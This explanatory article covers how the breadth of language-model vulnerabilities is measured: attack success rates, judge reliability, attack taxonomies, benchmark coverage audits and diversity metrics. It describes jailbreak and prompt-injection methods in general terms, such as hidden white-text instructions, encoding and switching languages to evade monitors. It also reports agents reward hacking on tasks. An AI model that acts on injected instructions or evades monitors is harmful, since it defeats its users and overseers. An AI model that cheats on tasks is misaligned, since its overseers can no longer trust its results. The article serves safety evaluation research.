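# Measuring the breadth of language model vulnerabilities

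## What separates a broad weakness from an isolated failure?

The breadth of a language model's vulnerabilities is the range of harmful requests, attack methods and settings in which people can make it misbehave. A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that learns from large amounts of text how to reply to a written input, or prompt. Developers do not want the model to help with fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, so they test it by trying to make it do so. Some prompt nearly always works. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust. Testers therefore learn little from one success about how weak a model is. Anyone who wants to compare two models or decide what to repair needs to know how far the weakness extends.

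### Safeguards and attacks

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output. Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. They can also add safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or replies that look harmful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also lists monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Developers can also search past conversations for patterns of misuse and ban the users responsible. Each safeguard misses some attacks, so companies combine several.

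Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer a safety margin. A prompt can get past such a classifier without producing anything dangerous if the request falls within that margin.

A jailbreak is an input, or a method of writing inputs, that lets a user get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone, usually not the user, hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. For example, a job applicant might put white text on a white page telling an employer's screening model to rate the résumé highly. This is possible because the model receives instructions and source material as one stream of text, with no reliable marker between them.

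Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it on purpose, by hand or with automated attackers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming often serves as an existence proof: it produces an example of bad behaviour without trying to estimate how common that behaviour is. In point-by-point testing, for example, testers look for individual failures and patch each one as they find it, with no plan for covering the whole range. They may well find something nobody had thought of, but the list of patched failures gives no estimate of how many remain.

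### What an attack success rate counts

To put a number on the problem, testers need a verdict on every attempt. The judge, a person or another model, looks at the request and the response and decides whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is then

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ total attempts × 100%.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran one family of automated attacks against Claude Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests. The judges confirmed 667 jailbreaks (8.5%).

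Both parts of the fraction can mislead. The numerator depends on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human verdicts on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses but also flagged some harmless ones. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%, so the same responses could make a model look safe or badly exposed, depending on the judge. To guard against this, Franco used a panel of five judge models from five companies and counted a jailbreak only when at least four agreed. The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes flagged by a first automated scorer, depending on the model and the attack.

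The denominator of a success rate depends on what counts as a try. Many published rates count requests instead of attempts, and count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, 392 attempts give a 98% chance. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 responses per request, while its rival scored 31% with one. Because the methods had such different numbers of attempts, the gap is very weak evidence about which is better.

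Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten "harmful" requests about political activities in a benchmark by Chu and colleagues, and judged that only one clearly broke the policy it was supposed to break. A model that answers the other nine gets a higher attack success rate without doing much wrong.

### Three senses of breadth

A risk category is a kind of harm an attacker asks for, such as fraud. An attack technique is a way of getting past safeguards, whatever the harm. People who call a weakness "broad" may mean that it spans many risk categories, many attack techniques or many settings, and a weakness can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in the others.

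Breadth over harms is the number of kinds of harmful behaviour that a single technique unlocks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour or very few, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. The distinction has had practical consequences, since a jailbreak that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described as narrow led to that model's suspension in June 2026. Definitions of "universal" vary. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so a technique could be universal for cyberattacks and useless for biological weapons. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. The institute had found at least one in every system it had tested.

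Breadth over techniques is the number of different methods that work against a single model. Franco tried four families of attack on Claude Opus 4.8. Two families that rewrite a prompt in response to the model's refusals succeeded in 8.5% and 7.7% of attempts, and one-shot persuasion succeeded in 3.0%. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in only 0.17% of almost 47,000 attempts. A developer can concentrate on blocking one method if only one works, but if three work, blocking one leaves an attacker two others. Rewordings of the same jailbreak should count as one method. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a search can reach a high number of discoveries by producing many such variants.

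Breadth over settings is the extent to which a failure recurs when circumstances change, such as the language, the length of the conversation, access to tools, or the version of the model. VentureBeat reported figures from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical computer interface with additional safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A change of language can also make monitoring ineffective. The UK AI Security Institute notes that an attacker might converse with a capable model in a language that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

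A result for one model version also does not carry over to the next. In Franco's tests, one-shot persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacker model in the later round, so the increase itself is more certain than its size. Between the same two versions, the success rate of the strongest attack on child-safety requests fell by almost half.

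Severity, meaning how much damage a success could do, is distinct from all of these senses of breadth. In a draft severity scale from July 2026, Anthropic scores breadth separately from how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The scale rates a technique as only informational if it unlocks dozens of tasks that free software already performs, because the attacker gains nothing. A narrow or unreliable technique can still get a high rating if it exposes, for example, an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of people use.

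Breadth is also separate from the chance of success on one try. One technique might work on every kind of harm but only once in a hundred attempts, while another works every time but on only one kind. VentureBeat reported that the graphical-interface attack on Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had carried an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 attempts would have been practically certain. The 17.8% average therefore probably hides large differences between test scenarios, with the attack succeeding easily in some and failing all 200 times in others.

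### Two models with the same score

An invented example makes the problem easier to see. Testers draw up a grid of five attack techniques and four risk categories. Each pairing of a technique with a category is a cell, so the grid has 20 cells. The testers make 50 attempts in each, 1,000 in all, and every attempt counts once. These are the successful attacks against Model A:

| | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Harassment | Privacy violations |
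|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technique 2 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technique 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technique 4 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Technique 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A fails every time in two cells and never in the others. Model B fails five times in every cell. Each model fails 100 times in 1,000 attempts, an attack success rate of 10%.

The two models need different fixes. Model A has two known gaps, so further training on those pairings, or a classifier aimed at them, might remove every failure the test found. The same approach would barely help Model B, where completely fixing one cell would remove only 5 failures out of 100. Its refusals are unreliable everywhere, so it needs a fix that makes them more consistent overall.

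An attacker's chance of success also differs between the two models. Suppose the measured rates are the true ones and attempts are independent. Someone who picks a cell at random and tries it ten times has a 10% chance of success against Model A, where repeating an attempt doesn't change the result, and a 65% chance against Model B. Someone who tries ten different cells once each has a 76% chance against Model A and still 65% against Model B. An attacker who already knows about one of Model A's gaps succeeds on the first attempt. The 10% figure the models share is therefore not enough to determine which is safer, because that depends on who is attacking and what they know.

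Real models show a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to versions of Llama 2, an openly available model, while varying the settings that control how random its replies are. The average chance of success on one try stayed near 20% in most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness. Although many requests became less likely to succeed, more of them went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. The model had shifted from something like Model A in the example towards something like Model B.

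Franco's comparison of three Claude models shows that average attack success rates can hide large differences in where models fail. Across the two attack families used on all three models, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. But across 55 kinds of request, the models mostly failed on different ones. Attacks concerning phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time against Opus 4.8, but never or almost never against either Fable model. Attacks concerning psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest overall rate but the highest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company choosing a model for a news site and one choosing a model for programmers could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from these results.

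### Where the idea of coverage comes from

Software developers were already measuring how much of a system their tests reach before language models existed. Code coverage is the percentage of a program's source code that runs during a set of tests, and programmers have used versions of it since the 1960s. If the tests run 800 of a program's 1,000 lines, line coverage is 80%, and the programmer can look up the 200 lines that did not run.

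Even in software, the percentage depends on what one counts. Suppose a short function does something only when two numbers are both positive. One test with two positive numbers runs every line, giving 100% line coverage, but doesn't check what happens when a number is negative. Full branch coverage is stricter because the tests must take each decision both ways. Even then, a line that has run may still contain a mistake, so high coverage doesn't show that the program is correct.

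A language model has no comparable list of things to test. The code that runs it is fairly compact, and almost any prompt runs nearly all of it, so line coverage would approach 100% after a single prompt. The model's response depends on billions of numbers set during training, and no one can read through them to find the ones that handle fraud. Testers can't list every possible input either. Wei and colleagues define the space a tester must search as all possible natural-language prompts, whereas any benchmark is finite and records the failures people knew about when they built it.

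Researchers have tried measuring coverage inside the network instead. Neuron coverage, a method first used on smaller neural networks, counts a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) noted a lack of criteria designed for language models, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) still described the use of neuron coverage criteria on such models as largely unexplored. The 2024 paper did find that jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts produce clearly different neuron coverage, which may help to detect attacks. Neuron coverage is much less useful as a checklist of what has been tested, because neurons do not correspond to kinds of harm or methods of attack. A test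 set could activate every neuron without including a request for help with fraud in Swahili.

In practice, testers choose the risk categories, techniques and sometimes settings themselves, and treat each combination as a cell in a grid. Coverage is the share of cells that meet a stated condition. Testers need to state the condition because "80% coverage" could mean that they tried 80% of the cells or that they found 80% of them vulnerable. Unlike the lines in a program, which exist before anyone tests it, the cells depend on the tester's choices. A tester who splits fraud into six categories can get a different percentage from the same attacks.

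## How are possible attacks divided into categories, and how many of these do public tests cover?

To measure coverage, a tester first has to divide possible attacks into categories. People have based these categories on rules about what models may do, published attacks, groups of similar texts found by a computer, and activity inside the model. The choice of categories affects which weaknesses a test can reveal.

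### Categories from policies and laws

Lists of harms usually start from documents that forbid them. In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues built *HELM Safety*, a public test suite from Stanford University, around a list of risks based on AI developers' own acceptable use policies. They picked five existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring method, to cover six risk categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They also checked which of 24 well-known models already had published results on those benchmarks, and marked only 17 of the 120 pairings of model and benchmark as fully evaluated.

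Laws can serve the same purpose. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 expert-written prompts about threats to national security and public safety, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the reply. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, based the prompts on US and international law and paired each one with a harmless counterpart to detect models that refuse too often.

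Testing a model against a list of harms can show where its refusals are weak. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns a written policy into test prompts. Across ten kinds of harm, the models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but did much worse on privacy.

These lists include only the harms that the people who wrote the rules thought of. They also sort requests by what the attacker wants and ignore how the attacker tries to get it, so a test can cover every category with plain requests and never try to get past a safeguard. This has happened with HarmBench. The benchmark's original version wraps harmful requests in 16 attack methods, but HELM Safety puts 400 of the benchmark's requests to 81 models directly, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page. Both versions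 produce a "HarmBench score", but only the original measures resistance to jailbreaks.

### Categories from known attacks

Researchers who sort attacks by method usually collect ones that others have described. *ATLAS* (2020, updated May 2026), from the American research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of this kind. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access to a model. A security team can check the catalogue for techniques it has never tried.

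Counting attack names is a poor way to count techniques, because one technique can have many names. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found a single automated attack under 29 different names across 376 papers. But broad categories can hide real differences between attacks. One category in the paper's scheme, for attacks that alter images, contains 126 separately named attacks.

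A catalogue of published attacks also reflects what researchers like to study. Criminals don't publish their methods, and a technique that is dull or awkward to test may never appear in a paper.

### Categories found by a computer

Some testers group prompts automatically. A language model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program then groups prompts with similar embeddings, and each group can serve as a category. This method can reveal patterns nobody had named, and it takes little enough computation to run on a million prompts.

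Researchers can also use embeddings to check whether a new set of attacks resembles an old one. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions), does this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Its attacks scored between 0.02 and 0.14 against those in existing benchmarks. These low scores are good evidence that the texts are new, but weaker evidence that the attacks exploit new weaknesses, because the same trick can look different in a story about a bank and a story about a hospital. High scores can also mislead, since two nearly identical prompts may differ in the one instruction that matters.

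The analyst also has to choose how many clusters to make, or how close two texts must be to count as similar. Because clusters form only from collected texts, a kind of attack missing from the collection has no cluster, and the analyst can't tell from the clusters that it is missing.

Neuron coverage is the percentage of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, so it does not rely on human categories or collections of known attacks. Pei and colleagues introduced it in 2017, mainly for networks that process images, including ones that steer cars. They reasoned that a neuron no test had activated might hide a fault, just as a line of code that has never run might. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage could make a set of tests worse, in that it detected fewer faults and its inputs were less natural. The tester also sets an arbitrary threshold for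 how active a neuron must be to count as covered, and lowering it raises the percentage. With language models, neuron coverage looks more useful for detecting jailbreaks than for showing which attacks remain untested.

### How merging and splitting change the figure

However a tester arrives at the categories, their size affects the result. Suppose a tester tries one technique on a model and finds that it works for phishing and for investment scams, but not for any kind of cyberattack, harassment or privacy violation. The tester could report this in several ways:

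| How the tester divides the harms | Cells | Cells found vulnerable | Coverage (found vulnerable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, cyberattacks, harassment, privacy violations | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| As above, but with fraud split into phishing and investment scams | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| As in the first row, but with cyberattacks split into four kinds | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Fraud and cyberattacks merged, harassment and privacy violations merged | 2 | 1 | 50% |

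The model and the attacks are the same in every row. Splitting a category raises the figure if the model is vulnerable in all the parts, and lowers it if the model is safe in all of them. A developer who wanted a low figure could therefore split the categories where its model does well and leave the others whole. Splitting categories can change the share of cells *tested* in the same way. Two coverage figures are comparable only if both testers used the same grid, preferably one fixed before they saw the results.

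### An audit of 932 studies

In May 2026, Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a grid to examine how much of the range of known attacks the main public benchmarks together cover.

The researchers began with 932 papers, published from 2023 to the first half of 2026, from a database of research on language model vulnerabilities. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the papers and picked out 6,366 mentions of attacks. The researchers kept attacks that someone could carry out on a finished model and excluded attacks on a model's training, such as planting bad data. After they merged duplicates, 2,521 attacks remained.

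The researchers then designed a taxonomy, a tree of categories with 507 "leaves", or narrowest categories, and the language model did most of the sorting. Of these leaves, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 for attacks that none of the papers mentioned but that appear in other security writing or seemed possible in principle. These additions partly offset the catalogue's bias toward published attacks.

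They then placed every leaf in a grid with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets and come from STRIDE, a checklist security engineers use to think through threats to a system. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Iyer and colleagues left out spoofing and repudiation, which they judged not to apply to attacks on a finished model, and adapted the other four. "Tampering", for example, became getting the model to produce harmful output, and "elevation of privilege" became hijacking the system or its tools. An attack belongs in the harmful output row if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and in the hijacking row if it succeeds only when the model does something, such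 as running a program.

The columns are techniques, sorted by the defence that each one gets past. Disguised text, for instance, belongs under obfuscation because a model that could decode every disguise would stop it. Attacks through images or sound have their own column, as do prompt injections. The last column, model internals, is for attacks that interfere with the model's inner workings or extract information about them. (It has nothing to do with neuron coverage.)

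The table below gives the number of leaves in each cell. Letters mark the cells that the three main benchmarks test: H for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo.

| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion and deception | Obfuscation | Images, sound and video | Prompt injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
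| Hijacking the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Leaking information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo test 6 of the 24 cells (25%), or 4 (17%) without the two that HarmBench covers only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells in Iyer and colleagues' table, although the researchers write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. The main division is between HarmBench, which tests whether a model will produce harmful text, and the other two, which test prompt injection against agents, so using only one kind leaves the other risk untested. The researchers also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which added no new cells.

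None of the six benchmarks covers service disruption, although published attacks of this type work well. One made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as much text as usual while still giving correct answers. The operator pays for the extra computing, but a judge who looks only for harmful content would see nothing wrong. Testers also have to record cost and response time to catch these attacks, so adding more prompts in the style of the existing benchmarks wouldn't be enough. The model internals column is also empty, but that is because many of those attacks require direct access to the model's workings, so a test that only sends prompts can't include them.

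Calling some of the other cells "covered" is generous, because the audit counts a cell as fully covered if a benchmark has either a dedicated set of tests for it or at least five methods that belong there. By this standard, HarmBench covers the largest cell, which has 125 leaves, with ten methods.

### How far to trust the 25%

The sorting is fairly reliable. Two experts checked a sample of 200 attacks and accepted the language model's choice of leaf for 92% of them. When Iyer and colleagues gave the same sample to a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, it chose the same row for 94.5% of the attacks and the same cell for 80.5%. A separate check of 13 papers found that the first model had missed 9 of 85 attacks, all little known. These errors affect the number of leaves in each cell more than the coverage figure, because the researchers placed each benchmark by reading its documentation.

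The cell for leaking information through prompt injection has no leaves, probably more because of how the researchers divided up the leaves than because of a lack of research. The researchers attribute the empty cell to a gap in the literature, but two published benchmarks test exactly this kind of attack.

The choice of STRIDE matters more than these errors. It is a framework for protecting a computer system from an attacker, so it gives a full row to service disruption, which lists of harmful requests usually leave out. But it puts fraud, harassment, biological weapons and every other kind of harmful text in one row, so a benchmark that covers one harm could fill the same cells as one that covers fifty. The grid therefore measures breadth over techniques and targets, but barely measures breadth over harms. It also leaves out languages, conversation length, and misbehaviour without an attacker,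 such as an agent cheating on a task its user gave it in good faith.

Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that a different grid would give a different figure, but they argue that their conclusion holds under reasonable changes. They write, for example, that splitting rows or columns can only lower the percentage, but it can also raise it. If they had split the harmful output row into fraud, violence, harassment and deception, and HarmBench's methods covered all four, the benchmarks would test 18 of 42 cells, or 43%. Merging rows can raise the figure too. If service disruption were part of the hijacking row, the benchmarks would test 6 of 18 cells, or 33%, and the grid would no longer show the most striking gap in the audit.

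Counting leaves instead of cells changes the result even more. The six tested cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, so the benchmarks would cover about 80% of known kinds of attack. Iyer and colleagues reject this figure because some cells have few leaves only because few people have studied them. Their objection is reasonable, but giving every cell equal weight is also a judgement. It makes disguised attempts to disrupt a service, a cell with one leaf, count as much as disguised attempts to get harmful output, a cell with 125. Neither method accounts for how often attackers use a technique or how much damage it does.

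The empty row is more useful than the percentage because it shows a benchmark designer what to build next. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and argued for this kind of map, which includes what a test cannot measure.

However, the audit covers only part of current testing. Its three main benchmarks date from 2024, and it leaves out private tests, which may cover more. Several newer public tests report results for many models.

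### MLCommons and the resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, released a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, explain how it works. Testers first put harmful prompts to a model in plain form and record the share of responses that are safe. They then repeat the test with jailbreaks applied to the prompts and use the same automated judge. The main result is the difference:

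resilience gap = safe rate on plain prompts − safe rate under attack.

If a model gives safe responses to 80% of plain prompts and 60% of the attacked ones, its resilience gap is 20 percentage points.

The text version has 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories, and the attacks include role-play, misdirection, encoding and changes of language. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* page reports that 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than on plain prompts. Six of them fell by two grades on a five-grade scale. No system did better than "Good", the middle grade, under attack.

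The gap can mislead as a measure of safety. A model that falls from 99% to 89% has a gap of 10 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5, though the second model gives far more harmful responses. The gap also doesn't measure breadth, because a 10-point fall could come from safeguards collapsing in one hazard category or from slight weakness in all twelve. Goel and colleagues do calculate a gap for each hazard and analyse the attack tactics separately, so a buyer could learn a good deal from the benchmark about where a model is weak. But the draft doesn't name the systems, so nobody can look up a particular model.

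MLCommons also warns that the judge makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions, with a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. The prompts are single messages in English, although some of the attacks involve other languages. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0, with named systems and more languages, in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed the version 0.5 draft as its jailbreak benchmark.

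### Gray Swan's separate scores

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for named and recent models. The company, which specialises in testing AI systems, runs 17 benchmarks across nine risk areas and reports each one separately. It keeps the prompts private so that they don't end up in training data. For the chemical and biological benchmarks, the score is the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. For reward hacking, it is the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Lower is better in every column. These are the results for three models that Gray Swan added in November 2026:

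| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three columns give some evidence about breadth over harms. Gemini 4 Neon does worse than both OpenAI models in all of them, so its higher rates don't come from a single weakness. Reward hacking, one of the three, has no place in the STRIDE grid because it involves no attacker. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs and scored 30.7% on a benchmark of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users.

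Breadth over techniques is harder to judge because the chemical and biological scores combine attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra could come from one method that works fairly often or from many that rarely work. The number of results also varies by model, with 16 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon, so a fair comparison should use only the benchmarks with results for both. A model with a missing result may still be vulnerable in that area, because it has not been tested there.

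Gray Swan also runs public competitions where people try to break models for prizes, and it uses attacks from these competitions in its benchmarks. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Competitors can invent techniques that no taxonomy includes. They also have good reason to repeat attacks that work, so the success rate depends heavily on which methods became popular during the contest.

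### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. It gives each of 56 models a single score, which is easier to use than 17. The index combines five tests, including a version of FORTRESS and a new set of prompts that use common attack techniques. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers similar but harmless ones. The first rate counts for more, but without the second, a model that refused everything would rank first.

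The weighted average can give the same score to models that behave differently. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 80. A model that refuses 75% and answers 90% also scores 80, although it complies with two and a half times as many harmful requests. Each rate is itself an average over several kinds of harm, so the overall score can't show whether a model's failures are concentrated in one kind.

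Artificial Analysis is open about how much the index leaves out. Its taxonomy has five broad risk areas, but the index so far tests only harms that almost everyone condemns: cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. These belong to two of the five areas, so the index could be said to cover 40% of the taxonomy. They are also 4 of the 15 more specific risks that the company lists as examples, or 27%. The company has postponed tests of bias, manipulation and privacy because the right response often depends on judgement or context, so the score does not measure how well a model handles them.

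Test conditions also differ between models. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but runs openly available models itself, without a separate safety classifier. This setup is realistic for an attacker who downloads a model, but less relevant to a business that plans to run the same model behind a classifier.

### When similar totals hide different weaknesses

Averages hide important detail for recent models too. In the *Adaptive Adversaries* benchmark, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, which its researchers treat as equivalent. But in one of the 21 scenarios, the rates were 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% for GPT-5.4. There were few attempts, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4, but those ranges don't overlap. The ranking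 of the models also changed a lot between scenarios, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same ranking every time.

Publishing results by category would help with this. *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, which sells AI security products, recommends that developers publish attack success rates for each family of attack strategies whenever they release a model. Buyers could then see whether a new version had fixed one kind of weakness and introduced another. Other rankings measure something else. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by how much it costs to jailbreak them. A model that is expensive to jailbreak could still be vulnerable across a wide range of harms once someone has paid.

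## How is breadth turned into a number?

A full grid of results is too detailed for most comparisons, so testers reduce it to one or a few figures. Which model looks weaker can depend on the formula they choose. For example, the two invented models introduced earlier both have an attack success rate of 10%, but Model A failed every time in two of its 20 cells and never in the others, while Model B failed five times out of 50 in every cell.

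### Counting vulnerable cells

The simplest measure of breadth is the share of cells in which at least one attack worked:

coverage (found vulnerable) = cells with at least one success ÷ cells tested × 100%.

Model A scores 2 ÷ 20 = 10% and Model B scores 20 ÷ 20 = 100%. This way of counting is useful when a harm is so serious that one success is too many, and when attackers can keep trying. But it treats a cell that failed once in 50 attempts the same as one that failed 50 times, and a single mistake by the judge can make a safe cell count as vulnerable.

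Testers can demand more than one success by setting a threshold:

coverage at threshold *t* = cells with a success rate of at least *t* ÷ cells tested × 100%.

With a threshold of 20%, Model A still scores 10% but Model B scores 0%. A high threshold picks out weaknesses that an attacker can rely on and a developer can easily reproduce, which helps in deciding what to repair first. One attempt in ten still succeeds against Model B, so its score of 0% does not mean it is safe. A small change in the threshold can also change the score sharply. Model B scores 100% with a threshold of 10% and 0% with a threshold of 11%. Testers can show such jumps by publishing coverage at several thresholds. Model A would score 10% at all of them, because each of its cells fails either always or never.

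### Averaging over cells

An ordinary attack success rate gives more weight to the cells where testers made more attempts. The alternative is to work out a success rate for each cell and then average those:

cell-averaged success rate = sum of the cells' success rates ÷ number of cells.

With 50 attempts in every cell, both methods give 10% for both models. The methods give different results when testers concentrate on attacks that work. Suppose testers notice that technique 2 works for fraud and make 1,000 more attempts in that cell. Model A fails every time, so its ordinary success rate rises to 1,100 ÷ 2,000 = 55%. Model B fails about 100 more times and stays at about 10%. The cell-averaged rate remains about 10% for both. Averaging over cells is therefore useful for data from public competitions, where people tend to repeat successful attacks.

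The average still doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B, but the success rate in the worst cell does, at 100% for Model A and 10% for Model B. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, argue that robustness depends on the worst case, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. They cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker, which changes its attacks in response to failures, in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model withstood the attacks in only 36% of scenarios. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique, but evidently did not pursue it far enough.

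### The quality-diversity score

Some automated searches give each attack a graded score, often from 0 to 1, and keep the best attack found for each cell. This stored set is the archive. The quality-diversity score adds up its contents:

quality-diversity score = sum of the best attack's score in every filled cell.

An empty cell adds nothing. The totals for Models A and B depend on how attacks are scored. If an attack scores 1 for working at least once, Model A gets 2 and Model B gets 20. If each cell holds one attack, scored by the share of its 50 repetitions that succeeded, both models get 2, because Model A has two attacks that always work (2 × 1) and Model B has twenty that work 10% of the time (20 × 0.1).

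Adding up scores caused a similar problem in a real test. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) searched a grid of 625 cells for each of three models. The cells differ in how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority the writer claims. Judge models scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1, and the paper counted a cell as vulnerable if its highest score was above 0.5.

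| Model | Cells filled | Cells found vulnerable | Quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 213.2 |

GPT-5-Mini has a higher score than GPT-OSS-20B, although the search found no vulnerable cells in it. Its score comes from hundreds of responses that scored just under the threshold, and it would be 0 if only scores above 0.5 counted. The paper's text describes GPT-5-Mini's score as the lowest of the three, but this is inconsistent with the paper's own figures.

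Munshi and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of cells filled, so GPT-5-Mini's coverage of 72%, the highest of the three, is the share of cells tested, whether or not they were found vulnerable. Even a full archive describes only the grid that the testers defined. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that grade reasoning, makes this point about its own 25-cell grid.

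### Measuring how varied the successes are

Diversity measures ignore the failed attempts and describe how the successful ones are distributed. One of the easiest to interpret is the effective number of cells. If *f* is the fraction of all successes that fall in a given cell, then

effective number = exp(−Σ *f* ln *f*),

where Σ means a sum over all cells with successes. The sum with its minus sign is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. If the successes divide equally among seven cells, the effective number is 7. If 90 of 100 successes fall in one cell and 10 in another, it is only 1.4, because the second cell contributes so little. The same formula works for techniques or risk categories.

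*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on prompt injection, uses two related measures. Normalised entropy is the entropy divided by its maximum, ln *K* for *K* categories, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The Gini-Simpson index is 1 − Σ *f*², the chance that two successes picked at random belong to different categories. Entropy is more sensitive to rare categories, and the Gini-Simpson index to the most common ones.

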